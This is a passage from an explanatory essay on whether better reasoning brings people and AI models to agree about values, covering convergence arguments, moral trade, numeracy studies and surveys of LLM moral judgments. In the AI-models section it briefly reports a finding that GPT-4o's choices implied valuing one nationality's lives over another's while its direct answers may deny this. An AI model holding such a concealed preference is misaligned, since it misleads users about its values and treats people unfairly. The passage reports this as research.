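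The proposal doesn't require everyone to converge, because the system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and would leave options open elsewhere. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require much more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory for everyone to find.

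The programmers would still have to choose the first definition of what people "would want". Yudkowsky hoped the system could use this definition to find a better one to replace it. He recognised that different reasonable starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or might each lead to a different one that a system using it would choose to keep. He was willing to accept the second outcome as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

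The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that choices like this are unavoidable. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. Someone who now cares about other people has to decide whether their idealised self would read it. The novel looks like brainwashing to them now, but it will seem like insight once they have read it. Giving the idealised self "full information" seems to require reading the novel, but full information might also include things that would damage anyone's judgment.

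People could use their present preferences to choose the procedure, but those preferences may conflict or be mistaken. Using the procedure their idealised self would choose is circular, like asking a divided club to pick its voting system by a vote under the best system. It is also not enough that people approve of a procedure after going through it, because thorough brainwashing would pass that test too. Carlsmith concludes that people may treat imagined, wiser versions of themselves as advisers, but have to decide how much authority to give them.

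This is a good argument against assuming that one correct procedure already exists. It is a weaker argument against the more modest hope that most procedures sensible people would choose lead to roughly the same values. Nobody has run such procedures to the end, so that hope remains a guess.

### Do people's values drift apart as they reflect?

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that unlimited reasoning probably wouldn't bring everyone to the same answer. They ask whether people will reach a future that is nearly as good as possible, and they don't think present agreement is much evidence that everyone will eventually want the same future.

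People with different goals often agree in practice because they need the same means. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both support hospitals, because illness interferes with both. As technology improves, they may run out of shared projects. The first might want to create beings who feel constant bliss but have almost no preferences, which the second would consider a waste.

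People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement that arises this way is weak evidence of where free and unlimited reflection would lead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will put them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so it may still be near the start of the walk.

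Whether the comparison is apt depends on what guides the walkers. If each step of reflection moves a person's view one unit up or down at random, two people who start together will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000. If good arguments also pull each view a tenth of the way towards the same fixed point before each random step, the typical gap settles at about 3 units, however long they reflect, and the effect of any difference in where they started soon disappears.

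So the dispute is largely about whether such a pull exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it might, for example if the arguments for one moral view are much better, or if having a good experience inclines any mind to believe the experience is good. Such a pull would probably affect aliens and AI systems as well as people. They therefore find it more plausible that very different minds would converge, or that hardly any would, than that humans would converge only with each other.

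Without a pull, they see too many *free parameters*, meaning questions that facts and logic leave open. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters must still agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. People who value several goods must decide how to trade one against another and whether the thousandth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. The procedure for reflecting has free parameters too, including how to resolve contradictions, how much to value simplicity and how far to move from one's original views. If there are 20 such questions, and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on all of them is about 12 per cent.

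How much this matters depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a nearly perfect future is a very small target, so even slight differences in values could lose most of the value that is possible. Choosing a speed limit requires less exact agreement. On the invented road, 100 km/h is the best of the three limits for anyone who counts a death as equivalent to between 175,000 and 500,000 hours. After reflection, people could still disagree widely within that range and all favour the same limit.

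### Reasons to expect more agreement

The case that unlimited reasoning would bring everyone to the same answer is stronger than the persistence of moral disagreement suggests. Many disputes over speed limits are about facts, and some apparent disagreements about values, such as those over legalising euthanasia, may be too. Others come from mistakes that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Greater intelligence should remove much of both kinds, but nobody knows how much disagreement would be left.

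Philosophy might also progress slowly because humans are limited, rather than because there are no answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy, so that the most celebrated philosophers are like "dogs walking on their hind legs". If so, centuries of disagreement among philosophers are weak evidence about what far better reasoners would conclude. A future person with advanced AI could run billions of simulated reflections from many starting points, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. If nearly all of them reached the same answer, that would be strong evidence of a pull toward it.

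People also naturally trust reflection, because they can often see what was wrong with an earlier moral view and explain the change in terms their earlier self would have accepted. An optimist about convergence can accept the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Most minds that actually exist might still converge even if some possible ones never would.

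People who share every value can still disagree. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a calculation that takes time and effort. A reasoner can increase *breadth*, the number of people, groups and relationships they consider separately, or *depth*, the number of steps ahead they follow the consequences. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, reasoning with breadth b and depth H takes b + bH units of effort. A reasoner limited to 120 units could consider 10 items over 11 steps, 20 over 5 or 40 over 2. Two people with the same values and the same limit could choose different combinations and reach different conclusions.

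Their worked example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator wants to reduce both extreme opinions and disagreement between neighbours, and can penalise either the extremists alone or the connecting person as well. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How far ahead the moderator looks | Penalise the extremists only | Penalise the connecting person too |
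|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Penalising the connecting person quickly stops extreme opinions from spreading, so it looks better over two steps. But it also causes resentment, which slowly spreads through all that person's connections and makes the penalty the worse policy in the long run. A moderator who puts the extremists and the connecting person in one group can't choose the better policy, however far ahead they look, because the model's rules then require the same treatment for all three.

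More time and computing power would end this disagreement, which supports the optimist's view. But this is only because both moderators have the same objective function, with the same weight on extreme opinions and on disagreement between neighbours. Kanwal and colleagues assume a fixed objective and say they don't mean convergence on a uniquely correct morality. Their model explains how unlimited reasoning could lead people who already share their ultimate values to agree, but it gives no reason to expect agreement between people whose ultimate values differ.

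Unlimited reasoning would probably bring people considerably closer to agreement, because so much present disagreement rests on errors. Complete agreement would also require either a moral truth that reasoners can detect or starting points that are already very similar. The arguments on both sides don't rule out either condition, so nobody should be confident about the result.

### Agreeing without acting

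Even if everyone agreed on what is best, they might not do it. A driver can accept that 30 is the right limit for a street and still drive at 45 when late for work.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see a problem whether or not moral beliefs always motivate people to some degree. If they don't, people may learn the moral truth and ignore it. If they do, people who like their present lives may avoid learning it, as some people avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity.

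Many people don't seem to want their values examined in this way. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them put it into practice. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after thousands of years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to find their idealised self, the person they would become after such reflection, alien and unwelcome. A patient adviser could explain the idealised self's reasons, but people might lack the background to understand them, much as a Sumerian priest would struggle to understand online privacy.

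A more hopeful argument is that wealth will make people generous. Suppose a person's satisfaction from spending s dollars on themselves is a million times the natural logarithm of s, and each dollar they give away adds 1. Spending an extra dollar on themselves adds 1,000,000/s, which is more than 1 until they have spent $1 million on themselves. With $100,000 they give nothing, with $10 million they give away 90 per cent, and with $1 billion they give away 99.9 per cent. Even someone with a weak concern for others would eventually give away almost all their money if they became rich enough.

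Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument, but point out that selfish desires don't always fade. Someone might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, and enjoy the thousandth as much as the first. If each dollar spent on galaxies added 2 units of satisfaction in the example, the person would never give anything away. Billionaires today also give away little. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that.

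### Trading without agreeing

People who never come to share a view can still make bargains that each considers an improvement. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. The philosopher Toby Ord called this *moral trade* in a 2015 paper.

Suppose one group in a town believes safety matters most and another believes freedom of movement does. They have to agree on speed limits for a residential street and a motorway. Each group scores the possible changes by its own values, so a 10 from one group can't be compared with a 10 from the other.

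| Change | Safety group | Movement group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the street limit from 50 to 30 km/h | +10 | −2 |
| Raise the motorway limit from 100 to 120 km/h | −3 | +8 |
| Make both changes | +7 | +6 |

Each change alone has one group against it, but both groups prefer the package to the present limits. An intelligent adviser could find this bargain without deciding which group is right.

The same idea could work on a larger scale. If most people wanted a comfortable future by ordinary standards and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible everywhere, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might together create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade among people with different values the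 most likely route to a nearly ideal future, and they expect advanced AI to help by finding bargains and making contracts reliable.

Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for rival purposes. Two religious groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade is also harder between groups whose desire for more never fades, because each can always use whatever the other has. It fails if people who hold a view have no power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most.

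Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose the movement group gains control of the residential street and threatens to raise the limit there to 70 unless the safety group accepts the higher motorway limit with nothing in return. A limit of 70 on the street would be worth −12 to the safety group and −1 even to the movement group. If the safety group gives in, it loses 3 and the movement group gains 8. If it refuses and the movement group carries out the threat, both are worse off than before. In either case, being able to bargain has harmed the safety group.

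The group that cares more about preventing a harm is easier to threaten with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extract resources from a person who cares about animals. Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose that out of 100 units of resources, 95 produce one unit of good each, and 5 go into carrying out threats and produce 20 units of harm each. The total is 95 minus 100, or −5, which is worse than producing nothing.

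A town could try to ban threats and allow only trades, but it would need a way to tell them apart. If the street limit had always been 70, an offer to lower it in exchange for a faster motorway would look like an ordinary bargain. The offer looks like extortion because the limit was actually 50 and the safety group seemed entitled to keep it there. The two groups would have to agree on who is entitled to what before they bargain, and that may be what they morally disagree about.

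## Do better reasoners agree more in practice?

Nobody has reasoned without limit, but some people and AI models reason better than others. Researchers can therefore check whether better reasoners agree more with one another.

Whether agreement among better reasoners challenges the argument about intelligence depends on what they agree about. Suppose a town's best planners give nearly the same estimate of deaths at 100 km/h, while its weaker planners give widely different ones. The argument includes the premise that intelligence improves beliefs about facts, so this agreement would fit it. The argument would be harder to defend if the best planners had started with different views on how many hours of travel should count as much as one death, and reasoning had led them to the same number.

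The planners' agreement also counts for more if they reached their views independently. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If they worked separately and all say yes, the odds that yes is right are about 69 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Both calculations assume that the question has a right answer, and a question about values may not have one.

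### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. For some people the study was about a cream for skin rashes, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun problem:

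| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues showed participants figures in which crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75 per cent) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84 per cent). The lower rate favours gun control, but a quick reader concludes that gun control makes crime worse, because crime rose in more than twice as many of the cities that had it. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers counted against gun control.

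They also tested everyone's numeracy, meaning their ability and inclination to use numbers carefully. Most participants (59 per cent) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, the most numerate tenth were right 75 per cent of the time, and politics made no real difference. In the handgun ban version, people at that level were right only 57 per cent of the time. Among less numerate people, those whose politics suited the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

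Kahan and colleagues explain this by what each person stands to lose. One voter's mistake about gun laws has no effect on crime, but that voter can lose the trust of friends and colleagues by holding a view they reject. Someone who is good with numbers may accept a quick reading when it suits their side, and do the harder calculation only when it doesn't. If so, better reasoning can push people further apart on a question of fact.

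Most later studies have not found this effect. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced it, six that failed to and three that got mixed results. One of the six teams, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, tested 746 people in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* and found no extra polarisation among the most numerate.

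Kahan and a co-author had replied that some of these failures might be due to small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and used the original numbers, with five topics instead of one. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics, but the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and 11.0 when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, this bias was about 19 points among less numerate people and about 2 among the more numerate. That is the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

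The larger study is more convincing, partly because the researchers published their plan in advance. If it's right, people who reason better agree somewhat more about facts, even though the political gap doesn't shrink. Suppose, with invented figures, that less numerate people are right 45 per cent of the time when the correct answer suits their politics and 36 per cent when it doesn't. Two political opponents reading the same table will give the same answer about 51 per cent of the time. If the figures for more numerate people are 75 and 66 per cent, the gap is still 9 points, but two opponents will agree about 58 per cent of the time, usually because both are right.

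None of this bears directly on values. A participant could read the table perfectly and still oppose a handgun ban because it restricts liberty.

### What philosophers agree about

Moral philosophers are trained to reason about values, so their agreement is more relevant here. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers of all specialties on 100 questions, and *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports the answers of 1,785 of them.

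About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards its denial. They were more evenly divided over what makes actions right. About 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 per cent consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. Three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible. About 63 per cent would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, and 13 per cent would not. But if the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, 22 per cent would push him and 56 per cent would not. The philosophers knew who would live and who would die in each trolley case, so they mostly disagreed about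 values or principles, not facts.

The survey shows that deep disagreements about values can remain after years of training and argument. It doesn't show whether the training reduced them, because that would require comparing philosophers with similar people who had never studied the subject, or following the same people as they learned. Philosophers' views also aren't independent, since they read many of the same books and their views can affect what they choose to study. For instance, most philosophers in the survey leaned towards atheism, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards theism. This could be because the specialists know the arguments better, or because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

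### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Experts can also disagree for a long time about facts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people with opposed views about the danger from AI. The worried group were specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results.

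The worried group's median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or something close to it. The sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent. Over eight weeks the participants exchanged arguments and looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. (Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two groups may have started from different priors.)

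These people disagreed about what will happen, which is a question of fact. Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

The debate is a reason not to expect intelligent people to settle every factual question quickly, particularly when there is little direct evidence. It also did not address how much people should give up to reduce the risk, which is a question of value. Two sceptics could agree that there is a 0.12 per cent chance that all 8 billion people alive today will die, or 9.6 million expected deaths, and still give different answers.

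### Do more capable AI models have more similar values?

AI models are easier to compare than people because researchers can ask models of very different ability the same questions. The results of these comparisons seem to conflict.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500. The events ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used each model's choices to calculate a score for every event, then compared the scores across models. Models that did better on a broad test of knowledge had more similar preferences.

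*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of AI models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. It measured how much nine factors, including age, sex and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, affected each model's choices, and compared the results with the human average. A model ten times as large was typically about 21 per cent closer to that average, so one a thousand times as large would be about 50 per cent closer. Large models also varied less in how close they were.

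In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 actions were, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly the company did last year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models rated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious, and cruelty and unfairness as more serious. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human ones.

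| Study | Question put to the models | Comparison | Result for larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two events is preferable? | One model with another | More similar to one another |
| Takemoto | Whom should a car spare? | Each model with average choices worldwide | Closer to the human average, with less variation |
| Kirgis | How wrong is this action? | Each model with average American ratings | Further from the human average |

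All three results could be true. A group of models can move away from people while its members stay close together. Kirgis's more capable models mostly moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. Kirgis's abstract also reports that differences between models grow with capability, but the main results show growing distance from people. Models can also resemble people more on one set of questions and less on another.

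Takemoto measures how far each model is from the human average, which shows only indirectly how much the models agree with each other. Two models that are each 1 unit from the average can be next to each other, or 2 units apart if they are on opposite sides of it. If both move to within half a unit of the average, they can be at most 1 unit apart, so a closer fit limits how much they can disagree. But the human average isn't necessarily right, and many individuals disagree with it.

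Mazeika and colleagues compared models directly, but part of the increase in similarity may come from steadier answers. If two models have identical underlying preferences but half the variation in each model's scores is random, the correlation between their scores will be about 0.5. If only a tenth is random, it will be about 0.9 with the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models contradicted themselves less often, so something like this probably contributed.

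More capable models may also come to share preferences that few people would call wise. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answers may deny this preference if someone asks about it directly.

### Turning reasoning on

Comparing small models with large ones mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences, such as knowledge and training. Users can turn extended reasoning on or off in some recent models, so the same model can answer either at once or after working through the problem. Madur (2026) used this setting in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* to test five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5.

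Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos and current controversies such as gene editing and autonomous weapons. Each model judged each scenario three times with reasoning and three times without. Gemini's reasoning couldn't be turned off completely, so Madur used the lowest setting. The majority answer in each set of three counted as the model's verdict.

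Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios. When Madur turned reasoning on, overall agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Five models form ten pairs. Six pairs agree when the models split four to one, and four agree when they split three to two. In the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement increased in ten of these scenarios, decreased in four and stayed the same in seven. But in four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, reasoning led one model to dissent, a different model each time.

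Reasoning added about 27 agreeing pairs in the disputed scenarios and removed 16 in the others. The net gain of about 11 pairs out of 1,000 raised the share of pairs that agree from roughly 90 to roughly 91 per cent.

Even the improvement in the disputed scenarios is uncertain. Madur made about 20 comparisons and says this result would not survive a correction for that many. Madur also chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them without reasoning, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared if the models had simply answered again. Repeated answers were fairly consistent, though, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the change.

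Reasoning changed a model's verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Madur also asked the models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and reasoning changed the theory they named more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

Reasoning may have helped with consistency. Within each of ten sets of scenarios, Madur altered only details such as a person's race, religion or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict varied within three sets, and with reasoning it varied within one. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two sets to one, and the other two models stayed at one. These are small numbers, but even a follower of Hume would expect reasoning to remove arbitrary distinctions, at least in people who don't want to make them.

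This is the most direct of the tests with AI models, but it is weak evidence of what unlimited reflection would do, because the models did little reasoning. The average per answer ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

The yes-or-no format is another weakness. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 dilemmas with more than 1.3 million questions. A model with a settled view should say yes to "Do you approve?" if it says no to "Do you oppose?", but models often gave the same answer to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, tended strongly to say no whichever question Huang used. Two models with the same habit could appear to share a moral view, and a change in the wording could make them appear to disagree. Decisions in the models' own words largely matched a separate measure based on ratings,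 so researchers can avoid much of the problem by not relying on yes-or-no questions.

### Larger majorities than people have

AI models can agree strongly about questions that divide people. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave ten scenarios to 1,649 Americans and 23 AI models from six companies. Each scenario describes a request to an AI assistant or a decision about an AI system, with two possible responses that favour different values. They presented each scenario twice, reversing the options the second time, and counted only choices that stayed the same.

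| Scenario | Response most people preferred | People who chose it | Models' choices that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to resign after a bad day, with little saved | Talk through the decision before writing the letter | 64% | 98% |
| A cancer patient wants to replace chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | State the evidence and survival odds first | 62% | 99% |
| A writer is about to send a badly written novel to agents | Say that it isn't ready | 72% | 87% |
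| Someone without a doctor wants a schedule for stopping antidepressants | Explain the risks and suggest affordable care | 57% | 92% |
| A comedian wants a satirical sketch that uses male stereotypes | Write it as requested | 74% | 30% |
| An engineer wants a more powerful drone for disaster relief | Help with the full specifications | 55% | 14% |
| A student is writing about racial gaps in school results | Include the contested research | 57% | 15% |

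In the first four scenarios, the models agreed with most people, but by far larger majorities. Mitic and colleagues summarise the human majorities as 52 to 74 per cent and the model majorities as 87 to 99 per cent, but the models' range fits only these four scenarios, where the human majorities were 57 to 72 per cent. In a fifth scenario, 65 per cent of the models' choices matched the human majority. In the other five, including the last three in the table, fewer than half did.

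Across all ten scenarios, the response most people preferred won an average of 60 per cent of their choices, and the response most models preferred won an average of 80 per cent of theirs, whether or not the two groups preferred the same one. When only the newest model from each company is counted, the models' average is 79 per cent. It should be higher than 80 per cent if greater ability were making models agree more.

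These disagreements are mainly about values, such as how to weigh honesty against a person's freedom to decide, but they are also partly about facts. Two people might respond differently to the engineer because they disagree about how likely someone is to misuse the drone. A model might therefore differ from most people because it estimates the risk better. That explanation is less plausible for the satirical sketch, where much depends on how far an assistant should respect the comedian's judgment.

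### Does shared training explain the agreement?

Companies train language models on much of the same writing and then adjust them in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that human raters consider helpful and harmless. Models might therefore agree because their training was similar. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is a main cause of the similarity they found, but they didn't test this.

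The reasons models give also point to a common source. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases. Three leading models matched the majority of human judges 88 to 89 per cent of the time. On one set of cases, both people and models also chose from ten moral principles to explain why an action was wrong. If one judge picks harm and justice and another picks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles picked, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 between people, 0.35 between people and models, and 0.69 between the leading models. So these models gave much the same reasons as one another, but often different reasons from people who reached the same verdict.

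Madur's experiment fits this explanation too. The models already agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios before extended reasoning began, and many of the scenarios came from well-known philosophical examples. A model may have learned the usual answer to the trolley problem from the many books and articles that discuss it.

Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to resemble one another. That suggests each company's own adjustments matter, although Kirgis couldn't separate their effect from that of differences in training data. Mitic and colleagues found that newer models from four of the six companies gave more weight to safety and equity, and less to honesty and autonomy, than older ones did. They suspect that the companies are responding to similar pressures, such as popular tests and attention from regulators, but they can't tell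 which pressure is responsible.

A model's level of ability doesn't fix its values, because training can change its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also trained one model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its new preferences carried over to questions that weren't part of the training.

However, agreement that comes from shared training can still be correct. Physicists learn from the same textbooks, and that is no reason to think they are wrong about gravity. Human writing contains centuries of moral argument, and more capable models might be better at recognising which arguments are good. Takemoto also found that models built for extended reasoning were closer to the human average than other models, even after controlling for size and model family. Shared data doesn't easily explain that difference, though the extra training that reasoning models receive might.

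Researchers could test whether shared training causes the agreement by training groups of models on separate collections of writing that contain the same scientific facts but opposite moral views, and then making every group more capable. The groups' values should stay apart if shared training is the cause, but move closer together if better reasoning leads to particular values. None of these studies did this. For now, shared training and similar adjustments seem the best explanation for much of the agreement between models, so a unanimous vote by 23 models on a moral question would be much weaker evidence than the same vote by 23 independent judges.

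### Agreement about proofs

Mathematicians with different training and tastes can agree about a result because they can check its proof one step at a time, often by computer. AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so greater reasoning ability has produced answers that mathematicians have good reason to accept.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disagree with AI companies about what the subject is for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

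Some of this dispute is about facts. Historians and teachers could study whether mathematicians learn less from a problem when a machine solves it first, and whether fewer students go on to become mathematicians. But both sides could agree on those facts and still disagree about which results are better. Suppose AI proved fifty theorems one year that hardly anyone could follow, and five the next year that gave mathematicians a new way to think about numbers. Someone who counts solved problems would prefer the first year and someone who values understanding the second, even though both accept every proof.
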